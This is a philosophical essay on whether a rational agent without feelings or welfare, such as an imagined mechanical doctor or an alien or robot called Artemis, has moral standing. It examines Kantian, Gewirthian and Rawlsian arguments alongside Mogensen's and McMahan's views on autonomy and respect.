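Delon's other kind of good offers the best remaining argument that the doctor has a welfare. In the cupboard it cannot examine patients, weigh treatments or use its skill, and perhaps exercising its agency in these ways is good for it whatever it wants. An objective list theorist could accept this. Many desire theorists could not, because they are attracted to Peter Railton's requirement that what is good for a being must be something it would find at least somewhat compelling if it were rational and aware. The doctor is rational and fully aware of its situation, and it sees no point in practising medicine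 except to help its patients. If Railton's requirement is correct, the passer-by has done the doctor no harm, but if something can be good for a being that does not find it at all compelling, the doctor may have a welfare.

He may still have wronged the doctor, because he treated a being that can make its own decisions as though those decisions did not matter. Someone can object to that without thinking the doctor was any worse off.

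## Must a rational agent regard itself as having moral standing?

The doctor in the cupboard could make that objection itself, by calling through the door that it had decided to see a patient at nine and that the passer-by had no business deciding otherwise. Some Kantian philosophers think every agent is committed to this attitude towards itself. They argue that anyone who acts for reasons must value herself as an agent, and that consistency then requires her to value every other agent too. Because these arguments start from what a being has to accept in order to act, they might apply even to an agent with no feelings or welfare.

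### Kant on rational nature

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant looks for something valuable enough to support a categorical imperative, a command that applies to every rational being whatever it wants. The things people want can't support one, because their worth depends on someone wanting them. A concert ticket, for example, gives a reason to queue only to someone who likes the band. Only something with absolute worth would give everyone a reason. Kant says that rational beings have such worth, because each exists as an end in itself and not merely as a means for others to use.

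Kant argues partly by elimination that rational beings are ends in themselves, with absolute worth. The objects of desire have worth only because somebody desires them. Desires have no absolute worth either, since Kant thinks a rational being would rather be free of them. Things without reason have worth only as means. That leaves rational beings, but it doesn't show that anything has absolute worth, so Kant adds a short positive argument. Each human being necessarily thinks of her own existence as an end in itself. Every other rational being thinks of its existence in the same way and on the same rational ground, so the principle holds for everyone. In a footnote, Kant calls this claim about other rational beings a postulate and promises to support it later in the book.

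Kant's conclusion is the Formula of Humanity, which tells people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. *Fellow Creatures*, a lecture by the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard, explains that Kant identifies humanity with rational nature, so the formula doesn't apply only to one species. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The value of autonomy and the foundations of ethics*, the formula requires at least that any agent affected by an action could rationally consent to it. It is hard to see how the doctor could rationally consent to being shut in a cupboard, since it has promised to see its patients and has no use for the joke. Kant later drew up a table of possible beings, sorted by whether they have rights and duties, and left the place for beings with duties but no rights empty.

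*The Formula of Humanity as an End in Itself* notes that even the basic elements of the formula remain unclear, including why anyone should accept it. The question of why anyone should accept it is pressing in the doctor's case, because the doctor looks after itself only for its patients' sake and doesn't seem to think of its own existence as an end. If Kant is describing how rational beings think, the doctor is a counterexample. He may instead mean that a rational being is committed to valuing itself whether or not it notices, but then he needs an argument for that commitment.

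### Korsgaard's regress

Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from the claim that people treat what they choose as good. On her reading of Kant, that goodness isn't simply there in the object. People take things to be important because those things are important to them, so they must take themselves to be important. Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, quotes another version, in which Korsgaard traces the goodness of anything back to the power of rational choice and says this power can play that role only if it has unconditional value.

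Korsgaard's own version of the argument concerns what she calls practical identity, a description under which a person values herself. Suppose a woman gets up at five to coach a swimming team. She has a reason to do so because she is the coach and values being one. But she could give up coaching, so we can still ask why it matters what coaches do. Korsgaard answers that a being able to step back from its impulses needs some conception of itself to decide which of them to act on. The woman would still have this need if she quit coaching. If she takes her reasons for coaching seriously, she must think that it matters what beings with this need do. Korsgaard concludes that the woman has to value her own humanity in order to act at all.

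The argument doesn't obviously require the agent to have feelings. Korsgaard uses "self-consciousness" to mean the ability to reflect on one's own perceptions and desires, and an agent without experience might have that ability.

Someone who thinks things can be good independently of anybody's choices can stop the regress earlier. Ridge observes that Korsgaard seems to share J. L. Mackie's and Gilbert Harman's worries about such objective values. The doctor may have no such worries. It gives a patient morphine because she is in agony, which it thinks is bad whatever anyone chooses. Its choice responds to the badness of her pain but doesn't create it. Langton (2007) argues that something can have objective value even if its value is extrinsic, meaning that it comes from something else. Morphine, for example, is valuable only because there is pain, but nobody's choice makes it valuable.

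Korsgaard could reply that the doctor still relies on its own judgement that the agony is a reason to act. But a navigator relies on a compass without thinking he owes it anything. Even if rational choice were the source of all value, it might not have the value it confers, just as a registrar can marry a couple without being married herself. The regress is most persuasive to someone who already thinks that value comes from choosing and that the source of value must be valuable in its own right.

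### Gewirth's argument

Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) begins with something less ambitious, an agent who wants to succeed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the argument from the agent's own point of view. With one step made explicit, it runs as follows:

1. I act for a purpose that I regard as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to act successfully, so I regard them as necessary goods.
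3. I must have freedom and well-being.
4. Other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being.
5. I have rights to freedom and well-being.
6. I have these rights simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. All agents with purposes have rights to freedom and well-being.

"Good" in the first step means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards. A burglar regards getting the contents of a safe as good in this sense. Freedom is the ability to control one's behaviour by informed and unforced choice.

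In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defends the move from step 3 to step 5 by supposing that an agent denies having rights to freedom and well-being. The agent must then accept that other people may take these away, and therefore that it may go without them. This contradicts its earlier acceptance that it must have them. Gewirth calls the rights in step 5 *prudential* because the agent bases its claim only on its own needs. They become moral rights in step 7, when the agent has to recognise that others have the same rights.

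Step 6 prevents an agent from basing its rights on something other agents lack. Lecture notes from Pomona College (2021) use the example of someone who claims rights only because he is American. He would have to say he would have no rights if he weren't American. But even then he would still be an agent, and so would still have to claim rights.

The same reasoning applies to someone who says she has rights because she is an agent *who can suffer*. The judge who lost all good and bad feelings at fifty could once have said this. She still has purposes, and still needs her memory and an honest clerk to decide cases. If the argument up to step 5 is sound, she must still claim rights, so her ability to suffer can't have been what entitled her to claim them.

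### Well-being without feeling

Gewirth uses "well-being" to mean the abilities and resources an agent needs to act successfully, and he divides these into three levels. An agent that feels nothing could need something at every level. If the word had its usual meaning, how well someone's life goes, his argument would apply only to welfare subjects.

| Level | Gewirth's examples | What an unfeeling mechanical doctor might need |
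|---|---|---|
| Basic: needed to act at all | Life, health, mental equilibrium, food | Power, working parts, clear reasoning |
| Nonsubtractive: needed to avoid losing ability | Not suffering theft, broken promises or slander | Accurate records and a memory that nobody tampers with |
| Additive: needed to gain ability | Education, income, self-esteem | Training in new treatments |

Deryck Beyleveld, who defends Gewirth, points out in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?* that these needs vary with an agent's make-up. His example is air, which human agents need but agents with a different biology might not. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) states Gewirth's principle for any intelligent agent. On this reading, a clerk who lies to the judge about the evidence deprives her of something she has a right to, even if the lie never makes her life worse.

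Beyleveld might not extend the argument so far. In the same work, he includes feeling and desire among the capacities that agency presupposes, and says that agents are essentially beings that hope and fear. If so, the doctor isn't an agent, and agency requires standing because it requires feeling. However, the argument in Beyleveld (2011), *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, needs only a "very thin" kind of valuing, a positive attitude to a purpose strong enough to make the agent pursue it voluntarily. The doctor seems to have this attitude towards its patients' recovery. Beyleveld derives his claim about hope and fear from the principle that an agent should take the necessary means to its ends or give up those ends. But the doctor can follow that principle by ordering more antibiotics when supplies run low, without fearing that they will run out.

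*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) doesn't require emotions or feelings for agency, but expresses doubt that Gewirth's argument is valid beyond human beings. It offers a related argument that if people choose to interact with machines as agents, and it is rational to explain the machines' behaviour by reasons, people must regard the machines as agents and owe them what they owe any agent. This argument is too weak to support the entailment claim because the obligation depends on a choice that people might not make.

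### From needing something to having a right to it

Martin Golding objected that he couldn't understand what a prudential right was. Gewirth replied that if there can be a prudential "ought", based on what a person needs for his own purposes, there can also be a prudential right. He added that people can claim rights against others who accept no common rules with them, as slaves did against their masters. That is true, but the slaves were claiming a moral right, so their example doesn't show that a claim based only on the claimant's needs is a claim to a right.

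Golding's more serious objection concerns an amoralist who never uses the language of rights. He says neither that he has a right to his freedom nor that others may take it away. He just tries to keep it. Gewirth had raised this objection against himself, and agrees that it would succeed if an agent could do without the word "ought" altogether, but he thinks no agent can. If an amoralist will die unless he takes an antidote, he must accept that he ought to take it. Gewirth infers that he must also accept that he ought to be free to take it, and therefore that other people ought not to stop him.

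The last inference is doubtful. Suppose two amoralists have swallowed the same poison and there is only one dose of the antidote. Each can think that he ought to take it and hope that the other will stand aside. Neither has to think that the other *ought* to stand aside, since the other has just as good a reason to take the dose. If "you ought not to stop me" means only that my plans will fail if you do, an amoralist can accept it, but it doesn't imply that you owe me anything.

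Beyleveld has another way to reach step 5. Suppose Albert decides to treat the needs Brenda has as an agent exactly as he must treat his own. He would then have to grant her rights. Beyleveld concludes that Albert's attitude to his own needs must already amount to claiming rights for himself, since he has only extended that attitude to her. The argument is ingenious, but the obligation may come from Albert's decision to be impartial rather than from his attitude to his own needs. Albert's own needs give *him* a reason to act. Once he is impartial, Brenda's needs also give him a reason to act, and this is the first point at which one person must respond to another's needs.

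Agents that don't care about their own future raise a further difficulty. If another doctor can treat the patients just as well, the doctor doesn't need its own freedom to get the result it values. Beyleveld's version copes with this surprisingly well, because he doesn't assume that an agent regards its agency as an end in itself, or even wants to keep it. Agents can waive the rights he defends, so the doctor could release other people from their duty to leave it free, and might well do so if a better doctor arrived. But the passer-by never asked to be released from that duty. If the earlier steps were sound, Beyleveld could therefore explain why the joke wronged the doctor even though its patients were fine.

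### From my rights to yours

Bernard Williams and others have objected that I claim rights because *I* need freedom and well-being, so consistency requires me to admit only that you have the same reason to claim them. Similarly, two candidates for a job can each see that the other has an excellent reason to want it without having to help the other get it.

Korsgaard accepts this objection to arguments from consistency, and adds that even a successful one would establish the wrong kind of duty. If I must respect you to stay consistent about my own value, I seem to owe it to *myself* to treat you well, and that wouldn't make you a moral patient. A man who respects the doctor only to keep his own thinking consistent is fulfilling a duty to himself, much as Kant thought people do when they treat animals well.

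Beyleveld replies to Williams that an agent must claim rights because it can't understand what it is to be an agent while denying that it has them. The agent's needs determine what it has rights to, but it doesn't reason from those needs to its rights in the way the objection assumes. Since the agent must claim these rights whatever else is true of it, it must regard agency itself as their ground and grant them to every other agent.

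*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports a computer verification of the step from "I" to all agents. The verification depends on a special notion of necessity from the philosopher David Kaplan. In Kaplan's sense, "I am here now" is valid because it is true whenever anybody says it, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else.

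This step is therefore valid, but what it establishes depends on what "right" means in step 5 and on whether the earlier step, from needing something to having a right to it, was sound. If an agent must believe that others are really bound to respect its freedom just because it is an agent, then it must believe that it is bound to respect theirs. If it need only *demand* that others leave it alone, then consistency shows only that every agent makes such a demand, which the amoralists with the antidote can accept without contradiction.

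Korsgaard argues instead that reasons are public, in something like the way that the meanings of words are. In her example, a student comes to a teacher's door and asks to talk, the teacher says she has a letter to finish, and they agree to meet at three the next day. Korsgaard thinks it is natural to describe them as reasoning together, with each one's reasons counting for both. She also points out that people can't hear a language they know as mere noise. When the doctor calls out, the passer-by understands it, so if he walks on he is ignoring someone.

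In *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, Beyleveld says that Korsgaard is wrong to accuse Gewirth of treating reasons as private, and that her appeal to language is unnecessary. The appeal also seems insufficient. The job candidates understand each other's reasons, but being able to share a reason doesn't show that one must act on it.

Korsgaard takes a further argument from Thomas Nagel. If you ask someone who is tormenting you how he would like it if someone did that to him, he will realise that he would resent it and would think his tormentor ought to stop. Unless he thinks he is special, he has to admit that he ought to stop tormenting you.

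The argument depends on the tormentor's resentment, so the doctor can use it without being able to resent anything. But the passer-by can reply, as he couldn't to a human prisoner, that he would hate being in the cupboard because he would be frightened and bored, and that the doctor is neither. He isn't treating himself as special, because he would say the same about any agent that felt nothing. If he would also resent having someone else overrule his decision, that part of his complaint applies to the doctor too. Korsgaard's question doesn't settle whether that part would be a good complaint on its own.

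### Believing that one has rights

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if every step of Gewirth's argument is sound, it proves only that all rational agents must *hold* that all agents have rights, not that all agents have them. It adds that this makes no practical difference, because nobody could have a better reason to respect a principle than that every agent must accept it.

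Even if a rational agent must regard itself as having moral standing, that belief could be false, and the entailment claim is about what others owe the agent. A man choosing between two jobs has to think that he could take either, even though the laws of nature may already have settled which one he will take. Similarly, if moral facts don't depend on what agents must accept, a being that is a moral agent but not a moral patient might be possible, even though no rational agent could consistently believe in one. When such a being reasoned well, it would wrongly conclude that it had moral standing.

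*If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* addresses the reader as "you", which makes it hard to notice the gap between having to accept a claim and the claim being true. The reader considers whether they must accept each claim. A reader who must accept a claim can hardly go on to say that it is false, but someone else can still ask whether it is true.

Some philosophers deny that there is any gap between what agents must accept about morality and what is true. Beyleveld suggests that a principle may be binding because every agent must accept it. On Korsgaard's view too, obligations come from the commitments of reflective agents, and there are no moral facts independent of those commitments. On either view, a successful argument about what agents must accept would also support the entailment claim. Someone who thinks that agony is bad regardless of what agents are committed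 to will need a separate reason to believe that agents have moral standing.

### Enoch's shmagent

David Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) challenges any attempt to derive norms from the nature of agency. A chess player has to follow the rules of chess, but someone who prefers a similar game with different rules needn't care that it isn't chess. Enoch imagines a being that takes this attitude towards agency. When philosophers explain that it can't be an agent without certain commitments, it replies that it is happy to be a "shmagent", which is as much like an agent as possible without those commitments. To answer it, the philosophers seem to need a reason for it to be an agent, and the nature of agency can't provide one.

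The shmagent isn't a counterexample to the entailment claim, because the claim concerns only full moral agents. The doctor isn't a shmagent, because it acts for reasons for as long as it exists, even though it wouldn't mind ceasing to be an agent. Enoch's objection matters more when applied to those who are supposed to respect the doctor. It would be strange if the passer-by owed the doctor nothing once he said he didn't care whether he counted as an agent.

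*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* replies that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This limited point seems right. A man who had no good reason to become a father still has reasons to feed his children. Similarly, the passer-by is an agent, so whatever agency commits him to may apply to him whether he likes it or not.

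Beyleveld adds that the passer-by can't coherently say he has motives for what he does while implying that he isn't an agent. Others say that agency has authority over people because they can't escape it. Enoch objects that someone who can't leave a game may still see no point in winning it. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have overestimated the force of this objection because both sides have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority. The objection therefore isn't fatal, but it shows that proving a commitment unavoidable isn't enough to explain why anyone should honour it.

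### Korsgaard's later view

Korsgaard already held in *The Sources of Normativity* that people have obligations to animals, whose cries express pain and so mean that there is a reason to change their condition. In the lecture and the 2018 book both titled *Fellow Creatures*, she gives animals a more central place by changing her account of what people value when they value themselves.

On the earlier account, a hungry woman's lunch is worth pursuing because a rational being has chosen it. On the later one, food was good *for* her before she chose anything, because she is a creature for whom things can go well or badly. When she decides to eat, she treats what is good for her as good absolutely, as something worth pursuing that others should take into account. Korsgaard writes in *Valuing Our Humanity* that in doing this we express the value we necessarily place on ourselves. If the woman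 values herself as a creature with a good of its own, consistency requires her to value the bear too.

This view supports moral standing for the bear but not for the doctor. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* names Korsgaard as one of the Kantians who now base moral patiency on sentience instead of rationality. If only sentient beings have a good of the relevant kind, an agent that feels nothing lacks what the woman values in herself. Anyone who uses the later view to defend the entailment claim must therefore show that every agent has feelings, or that an agent can have a good of its own without them. Either way, the claim again depends on feeling or interests, so the appeal to what agents must value doesn't support it independently.

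A critic of the later view can say that the woman values her lunch because it sustains a *rational* being. On that description she needn't value the bear, but she may have to value the doctor. Her eating lunch fits both descriptions, because she is both an animal and a rational agent. She can't tell by reflecting on her own case which of the two she has to value, or whether she values only the combination.

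The later view also separates making moral laws from having a good that those laws protect, which Kant treated together. Bears have a good but make no laws. The doctor might help work out what everyone owes the patients, although nothing is good or bad for the doctor. It would still make its own decisions, which others could respect or override. The doctor has the capacity to reflect, to act on moral considerations and to live by its own values. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes a view, which Rawls drew mainly from Kant, on which this capacity is what matters most about people morally.

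## Is an autonomous agent with no welfare owed respect?

Suppose a widow decides to spend most of her savings on a boat. Her brother, who collects her post, throws away the seller's letter, and somebody else buys the boat. She never finds out what he did. She would have hated sailing and run short of money within a year, so he has done her some good. Most people would still say that he wronged her, because it was her money and her decision.

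Warren Quinn's distinction between two parts of morality, from a 1984 essay reprinted as *Abortion* (1994), explains how both can be true. As Mogensen describes it, the *morality of humanity*, in the sense of being humane, is about the welfare of other people and animals. The *morality of respect* limits what people may do to rational agents, because such agents have authority over their own lives even when they use it badly. In the brother's case, humanity counted in favour of what he did and respect against it.

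A vet who vaccinates a struggling dog does not disrespect it. Dogs, like many other animals, seem to fall only under the morality of humanity, which is concerned with welfare. Mogensen asks whether there could be a being in the opposite position, with no welfare to protect but with decisions that others must respect. The doctor in the cupboard might be such a being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought that the only proper objects of respect are rational autonomous agents and the moral law they make. Mogensen needs only the weaker claim that some of what people owe one another comes from respect rather than from concern for welfare.

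The two parts may overlap. McMahan (1995), in *Killing and Equality*, counts violating someone's autonomy as one way of harming her. On that view, the brother both helped and harmed the widow, and any being whose autonomy others can violate has a welfare. Such a being would not be only an agent, because a being that others can harm is a moral patient on nearly every view.

### Artemis

Mogensen calls his imaginary agent Artemis, and says she might be an alien or a robot. He lists conditions that together are enough to make her autonomous:

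- She decides what to do by rational reflection, which includes judging what is good or what she ought to do.
- Her judgements are reasonably accurate and consistent, and she acts on them.
- She is good at finding out relevant facts, such as what her options are and what they would lead to.
- She has the right kind of history. For example, nobody has bypassed her control over her own mind to give her values that she can't shed and that determine what she does.

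He doesn't say that an agent must meet these conditions to be autonomous. Some philosophers think a woman who acts on her feelings against her better judgement can also be autonomous, and he doesn't dispute this.

The doctor easily meets the conditions about reflection and competence. Whether it meets the condition about history depends on how it came to care about its patients. If its builders made it unable ever to give up that commitment, Mogensen's argument doesn't cover the doctor. So suppose the doctor has examined the commitment, could have abandoned it, and decided to keep it.

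### Autonomy without welfare

Mogensen argues that Artemis could lack welfare because welfare requires affect and autonomy doesn't.

His case for the claim about welfare goes well beyond desire theories. Hedonists accept the claim, and so do philosophers who identify welfare with happiness. Others think an agent's life goes well when it contains what she values, but they usually add that valuing something partly consists in being disposed to have emotions about it. Many of the goods on objective lists also involve feeling, such as loving relationships and the enjoyment of beauty. Even achievement may involve feeling, since it takes effort, and effort may require a capacity for negative affect. Railton's idea that what is good for someone has to resonate with her underlies all of this, and nothing can resonate with Artemis if she has no affect.

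Dale Dorsey accepts that idea but thinks a person can value something without any feeling. His example is Stan, a successful lawyer who judges that he would be better off in a small town near his family. Stan is so burnt out that he feels nothing about the prospect, yet Dorsey says he values it. Mogensen replies that the burn-out is only masking Stan's disposition to feel something. He then imagines a different Stan, who sincerely believes that small-town life would be best for him but loves the noise of the city and turns glum whenever he visits the town. This Stan's belief seems mistaken, but his bad feelings about the town may be why living there would be bad for him. Artemis has no feelings either way, so we can infer little about her from his case.

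Mogensen tries to show that Artemis might also lack any goods that don't require feeling. Some philosophers think it is good for a being to fulfil its nature, but they usually mean the nature of a living thing, and Artemis could be a robot. Knowledge might be another such good, but it requires belief, and she might have only degrees of confidence. The reply about knowledge seems strained. If a doctor is 99 per cent confident of a diagnosis, for good reasons, and is right, that confidence seems to have most of what makes knowledge worth having. Mogensen admits that he can't exclude every good of this kind. Some philosophers count self-government as good for whoever has it. If they are right, every autonomous agent has a welfare, and people must take it into account.

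The claim that autonomy doesn't need affect faces three objections. One comes from the Humean theory of motivation. On this theory, Artemis can't act without desires, and desires like Radioman's, which merely push him to turn on radios, don't make an action sensible. Smithies thinks only a felt attraction could make it sensible. Mogensen thinks a judgement that the action is worth doing can too, and that a single mental state could be both that judgement and a desire.

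Another objection comes from *non-cognitivism*, the view that moral judgements don't describe the world as ordinary beliefs do. If moral judgements are feelings, Artemis can't make any, but a non-cognitivist doesn't have to say that they are. According to Allan Gibbard, to think an action rational is to accept a norm that permits it. Accepting a norm roughly means tending to follow it and being ready to defend it sincerely in discussion, and Artemis could do both.

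The last objection starts from Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions *are* judgements, which might suggest that Artemis has emotions whenever she judges anything. But neither of them thinks that all judgements are emotions. On such a view, fear might be a hasty judgement about a threat to something one cares about and can't control. Artemis could reach the same conclusion about the threat calmly.

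### Can anyone wrong her?

If people have reasons to respect one another's choices that don't come from concern for welfare, Mogensen doesn't see why those reasons should lapse when the chooser has no welfare. They might lapse if respecting people's autonomy just means respecting their pursuit of what they think is good *for them*, but he argues against this. In his example, you worry about your vegan housemate's health, so you slip pieces of meat into her lentil stew that are too small for her to notice. This is wrong even if she avoids meat for moral reasons that have nothing to do with her own good.

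The stew example shows that a choice can deserve respect without being about the chooser's welfare. But the housemate has a welfare, so the example doesn't show that a chooser without one would be owed respect. Having a welfare could be a necessary condition for being owed respect without being part of the reason for it. Promises have a condition of this kind. If you promised to return a book, you should return it because you promised. The promise wouldn't bind you if someone had forced it out of you, but the absence of force isn't part of the reason to return the book.

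Welfare would be a condition of being owed respect if respect only made sense towards someone to whom being overridden *matters*. The housemate would be horrified to learn about the meat, while Artemis would feel nothing. But you have wronged the housemate even if she never finds out. Suppose instead that she finds out years later and, being a placid person, isn't upset. She tells you that it was her decision and moves out. Her complaint seems just as good as if she were horrified, and she makes it without mentioning her feelings. Artemis could make the same complaint and act on it in the same way, so in one sense being overridden does matter to Artemis. If "matters" has to mean something felt, the objection assumes that respect requires sentience, which needs the same defence as any other sentience requirement. However, the placid housemate still has feelings about other things, so her case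 can't prove that a being with no feelings at all has a complaint.

The ethics of killing offers evidence from human cases, which don't require us to imagine an agent with no welfare. McMahan considers the view that, other things being equal, killing is worse the more it harms the victim. In one case, a soldier shoots Young, who is twenty, and another soldier shoots Old, who is ninety and has a few weeks to live. Young loses far more, but the killings seem equally wrong. They also seem equally wrong when the victims are Bright, who is clever and cheerful, and Dull, who is neither and would have had a less happy future.

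Perhaps these judgements are really about the killers. If two thieves each try to steal something worth $1,000, but one of the objects turns out to be worth a dollar, the thieves are equally bad even though one theft is worse than the other. But the killings still seem equally wrong to McMahan when he carefully separates how wrong they are from how bad the killers are.

Mogensen adds the case of a woman so badly off that living longer would not improve her life as a whole. Painlessly killing her against her wishes is still seriously wrong. He takes up McMahan's later explanation that people have a standing because they can direct their own lives, and that this standing doesn't depend on how good those lives are. This explains why the killings are equally wrong, and if it is correct, it appears to apply to Artemis too.

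Mogensen also asks whether it would be permissible to kill any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a huckleberry. He thinks it would not, even if nobody with feelings cared about such beings. But the hamster case resembles Chalmers's examples of Vulcans, and Smithies's worry about imagined feelings applies again. The argument from Young and Old is better evidence because everyone in it is human.

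If autonomy is what protects Artemis, her protection depends on what she decides. Scrapping the doctor without asking, when an equally good replacement is ready, ignores its right to decide, but the wrong is like taking a friend's umbrella when she would gladly have lent it. Scrapping a Vulcan who has unfinished work and refuses to be scrapped would be far worse.

Respect also seems to entitle an agent to less than having a welfare would. A man who needs money for food has some claim on other people's help. As Mogensen points out, he has no such claim if he wants the money to give to his church, even if he cares more about the church than about eating. If the doctor has no welfare, people still must not lock it up, but they have no duty of beneficence towards it. When it asks for antibiotics, only its patients have a claim to help.

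### Does autonomy need consciousness?

Mogensen doesn't claim that every possible autonomous agent has moral standing. Artemis might be a Vulcan, who has experiences but no affect, and Mogensen is much less sure what to say about an agent with no experiences.

| View | Conscious agent without affect | Agent with no consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy is enough for standing and doesn't need consciousness | Others owe it respect | Others owe it respect |
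| Autonomy needs consciousness | Others owe it respect | It isn't autonomous, so it has no claim to respect on this ground |
| Autonomy doesn't need consciousness but gives standing only to conscious beings | Others owe it respect | It is autonomous, but that gives it no claim to respect |

Mogensen thinks the view in the last row looks uncomfortably like prejudice. It implies that overriding one agent's decision is wrong but doing the same to another is not, because the second agent lacks a property that played no part in the decision. A defender can reply that the acts differ because an unconscious agent is not somebody things can happen to in the relevant sense, but this is the very claim that critics of the consciousness requirement dispute.

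The view in the middle row may be true because of what consciousness is. *Global workspace* theories hold that consciousness is the broadcasting of information across the mind, and an agent that governs itself needs something similar because it has to bring all its reasons together. On *higher-order* theories, a mental state is conscious when its owner has another mental state about it. Stepping back from a desire to ask whether to act on it seems to involve having a mental state about that desire. If one of these theories is true, whatever makes Artemis autonomous might also make her conscious.

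Mogensen takes this possibility seriously but sees gaps in the argument for it. A mind might have a unified point of view without consisting of separate systems that share information. The higher-order states that make a mind conscious might also be a kind of inner perception, while reflecting on one's desires requires only thoughts. Even if zombies can't exist, we can describe them without contradiction, and perhaps a moral theory should give sensible answers about them. Similarly, a theory of what children owe their parents should give sensible answers about a story in which you had different parents, even if you could not have had them. Anyone who thinks people may destroy zombies for trivial reasons will therefore doubt that autonomy alone gives a being moral standing.

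He finds a different argument more promising. To be autonomous, Artemis must form her beliefs rationally. When you see snow in the garden, your visual experience seems to be part of what justifies you in believing that it has snowed. People with *blindsight*, who have no visual experience in part of their visual field, can often guess correctly what is there when prompted, but they don't seem justified in believing it. Perhaps a zombie is in the same position with everything it perceives, and so isn't rational enough to be autonomous.

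But blindsight patients lack more than experience. They also need prompting and think they are guessing. The zombie firefighter notices smoke unprompted, checks its source, and changes its mind if it turns out to be steam. It is much less clear that the zombie's beliefs are unjustified.

If autonomy does need consciousness, the firefighter has no autonomy for others to respect. It could still be an agent-only being, but only if it could be morally responsible without governing itself. Otherwise, it isn't a full moral agent.

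### Rawls's two moral powers

In *Artificial Persons*, Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar reach a similar conclusion from political philosophy. They start from *Political Liberalism*, in which John Rawls asks how citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality can live together justly as free equals. Rawls wanted an account of persons that all reasonable citizens could accept, so he avoided controversial claims about souls or minds. He ascribes two *moral powers* to persons. The first is the capacity for a *sense of justice*, which is the ability to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. The second is the capacity for a *conception of the good*, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth having and doing in life. Anyone who has both to a minimum degree counts as a full and equal citizen, and having more of either doesn't make anyone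 count for more.

A citizen needs both powers to take part in fair cooperation. Others couldn't rely on someone with no sense of justice to keep to fair terms. Someone with no conception of the good would have no ends for others to help or obstruct, so on this account they wouldn't need to justify their actions to him. The doctor wants nothing for itself, but Rawls allows that the flourishing of others can be part of a person's own good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the example of an altruist who lives to relieve suffering and doesn't care how her own life feels. If she has a conception of the good, the doctor seems to have one too.

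Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a being without any experience could in principle have both powers. Understanding and applying principles of justice are intellectual abilities, so the difficult part of the sense of justice is acting *from* the principles. Rawls contrasts people who act from them with people who comply only while it suits them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think the important difference is what each would do if cheating benefited them. A being without feelings could be as steadfast as a human, and people could test it more thoroughly, for instance by checking whether it votes for the same rules when it is in the majority and when it is in the minority.

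Being steadfast isn't quite enough. One mechanism they mention that could play the part of human motivation monitors a system and intercepts any unjust action it proposes. That would make the system's conduct reliable, but a thief isn't made honest by a guard who always stops him. The sense of justice has to guide the agent's own choices, though that doesn't obviously require feeling.

One might object that a being that feels nothing can't have a conception of the good, because nothing can be good for it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that, for Rawls, citizens have claims because they choose and revise their own ends and take responsibility for them, not because of their welfare. Feeling strongly about an end gives it no extra weight. The state distributes *primary goods*, such as rights, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. A machine devoted to science,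 for example, could spend its income on computing power.

They also consider Mogensen's thought that nothing can be good for a being that is emotionally indifferent to everything. They reply that philosophers insist on resonance because people are the authorities on their own good, so it would be perverse to use that idea to overrule an agent that has worked out its own good. This reply confuses the authority to make a decision with being right about what one will gain from it. The widow had authority over her savings, but she was wrong about the boat. The machine could likewise have authority over its projects even if their success did it no good, which is all Mogensen's argument requires.

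However, Rawls's framework would give such a machine more than Mogensen's does. For Mogensen, respecting Artemis mainly means not interfering with her. A Rawlsian citizen also has a claim to a fair share of income, and may spend it on computing power or give it to a church.

### Should persons also have to be sentient?

A critic could accept all this and add that persons must also be sentient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object that sentience doesn't belong in an account that all reasonable citizens are supposed to accept, because people disagree too much about what it is. Their other arguments might also persuade people who don't share Rawls's concern with neutrality.

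One argument is about fairness. Suppose that machines with both powers have worked alongside humans for years and kept to the rules. When the proceeds are shared out, the humans tell the machines that they get nothing because they lack "champagne understanding", the kind that comes with experience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think no one could justify these terms to the machines. A critic will answer that nobody owes a tractor a share of the harvest. Unlike a tractor, the machines can understand the terms and object to them, which is a good reason to take their claim seriously. But the critic denies that an unconscious being's objection gives anyone a reason, so the argument will mainly persuade people who already think that any being able to ask for a justification is owed one.

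Another argument against requiring persons to be sentient is about proportion. Suppose an upgrade gives a machine with both powers a dim sentience, like a shrimp's, and changes nothing else. Under the requirement, the machine's moral standing goes from that of a chair to that of a human citizen, which seems far too large a change for so small an upgrade. A defender of the requirement can reply that sentience has to be connected to the machine's projects, so that it minds how they go, and that a faint sensation unconnected to them would change nothing.

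Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect some people to demand more than minimal feeling for full citizenship, and they think any such demand leads to trouble. If citizenship required as much feeling as humans ordinarily have, people with very faint feelings, like those Chalmers imagines, might not qualify. They also think it would be insulting for the state to inspect anyone's inner life before deciding whether to let them vote. The first objection counts against a high threshold, but not against requiring some feeling connected to what a being cares about. The second is a good reason not to test people, but a government may have to presume that a being is sentient even if it isn't.

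### From politics to moral standing

Rawls could be right that citizens shouldn't appeal to theories of consciousness when deciding who has political rights, even if nobody owes anything to a being without experience. Similarly, a government can treat all religions alike without deciding which is true, and its neutrality isn't evidence that any of them is. Rawls's account was never a general theory of moral standing. It leaves out animals, for example, although he thought people owed them compassion. So a being that lacks the moral powers may still have moral standing, and having those powers shows at most how a liberal state should treat a being.

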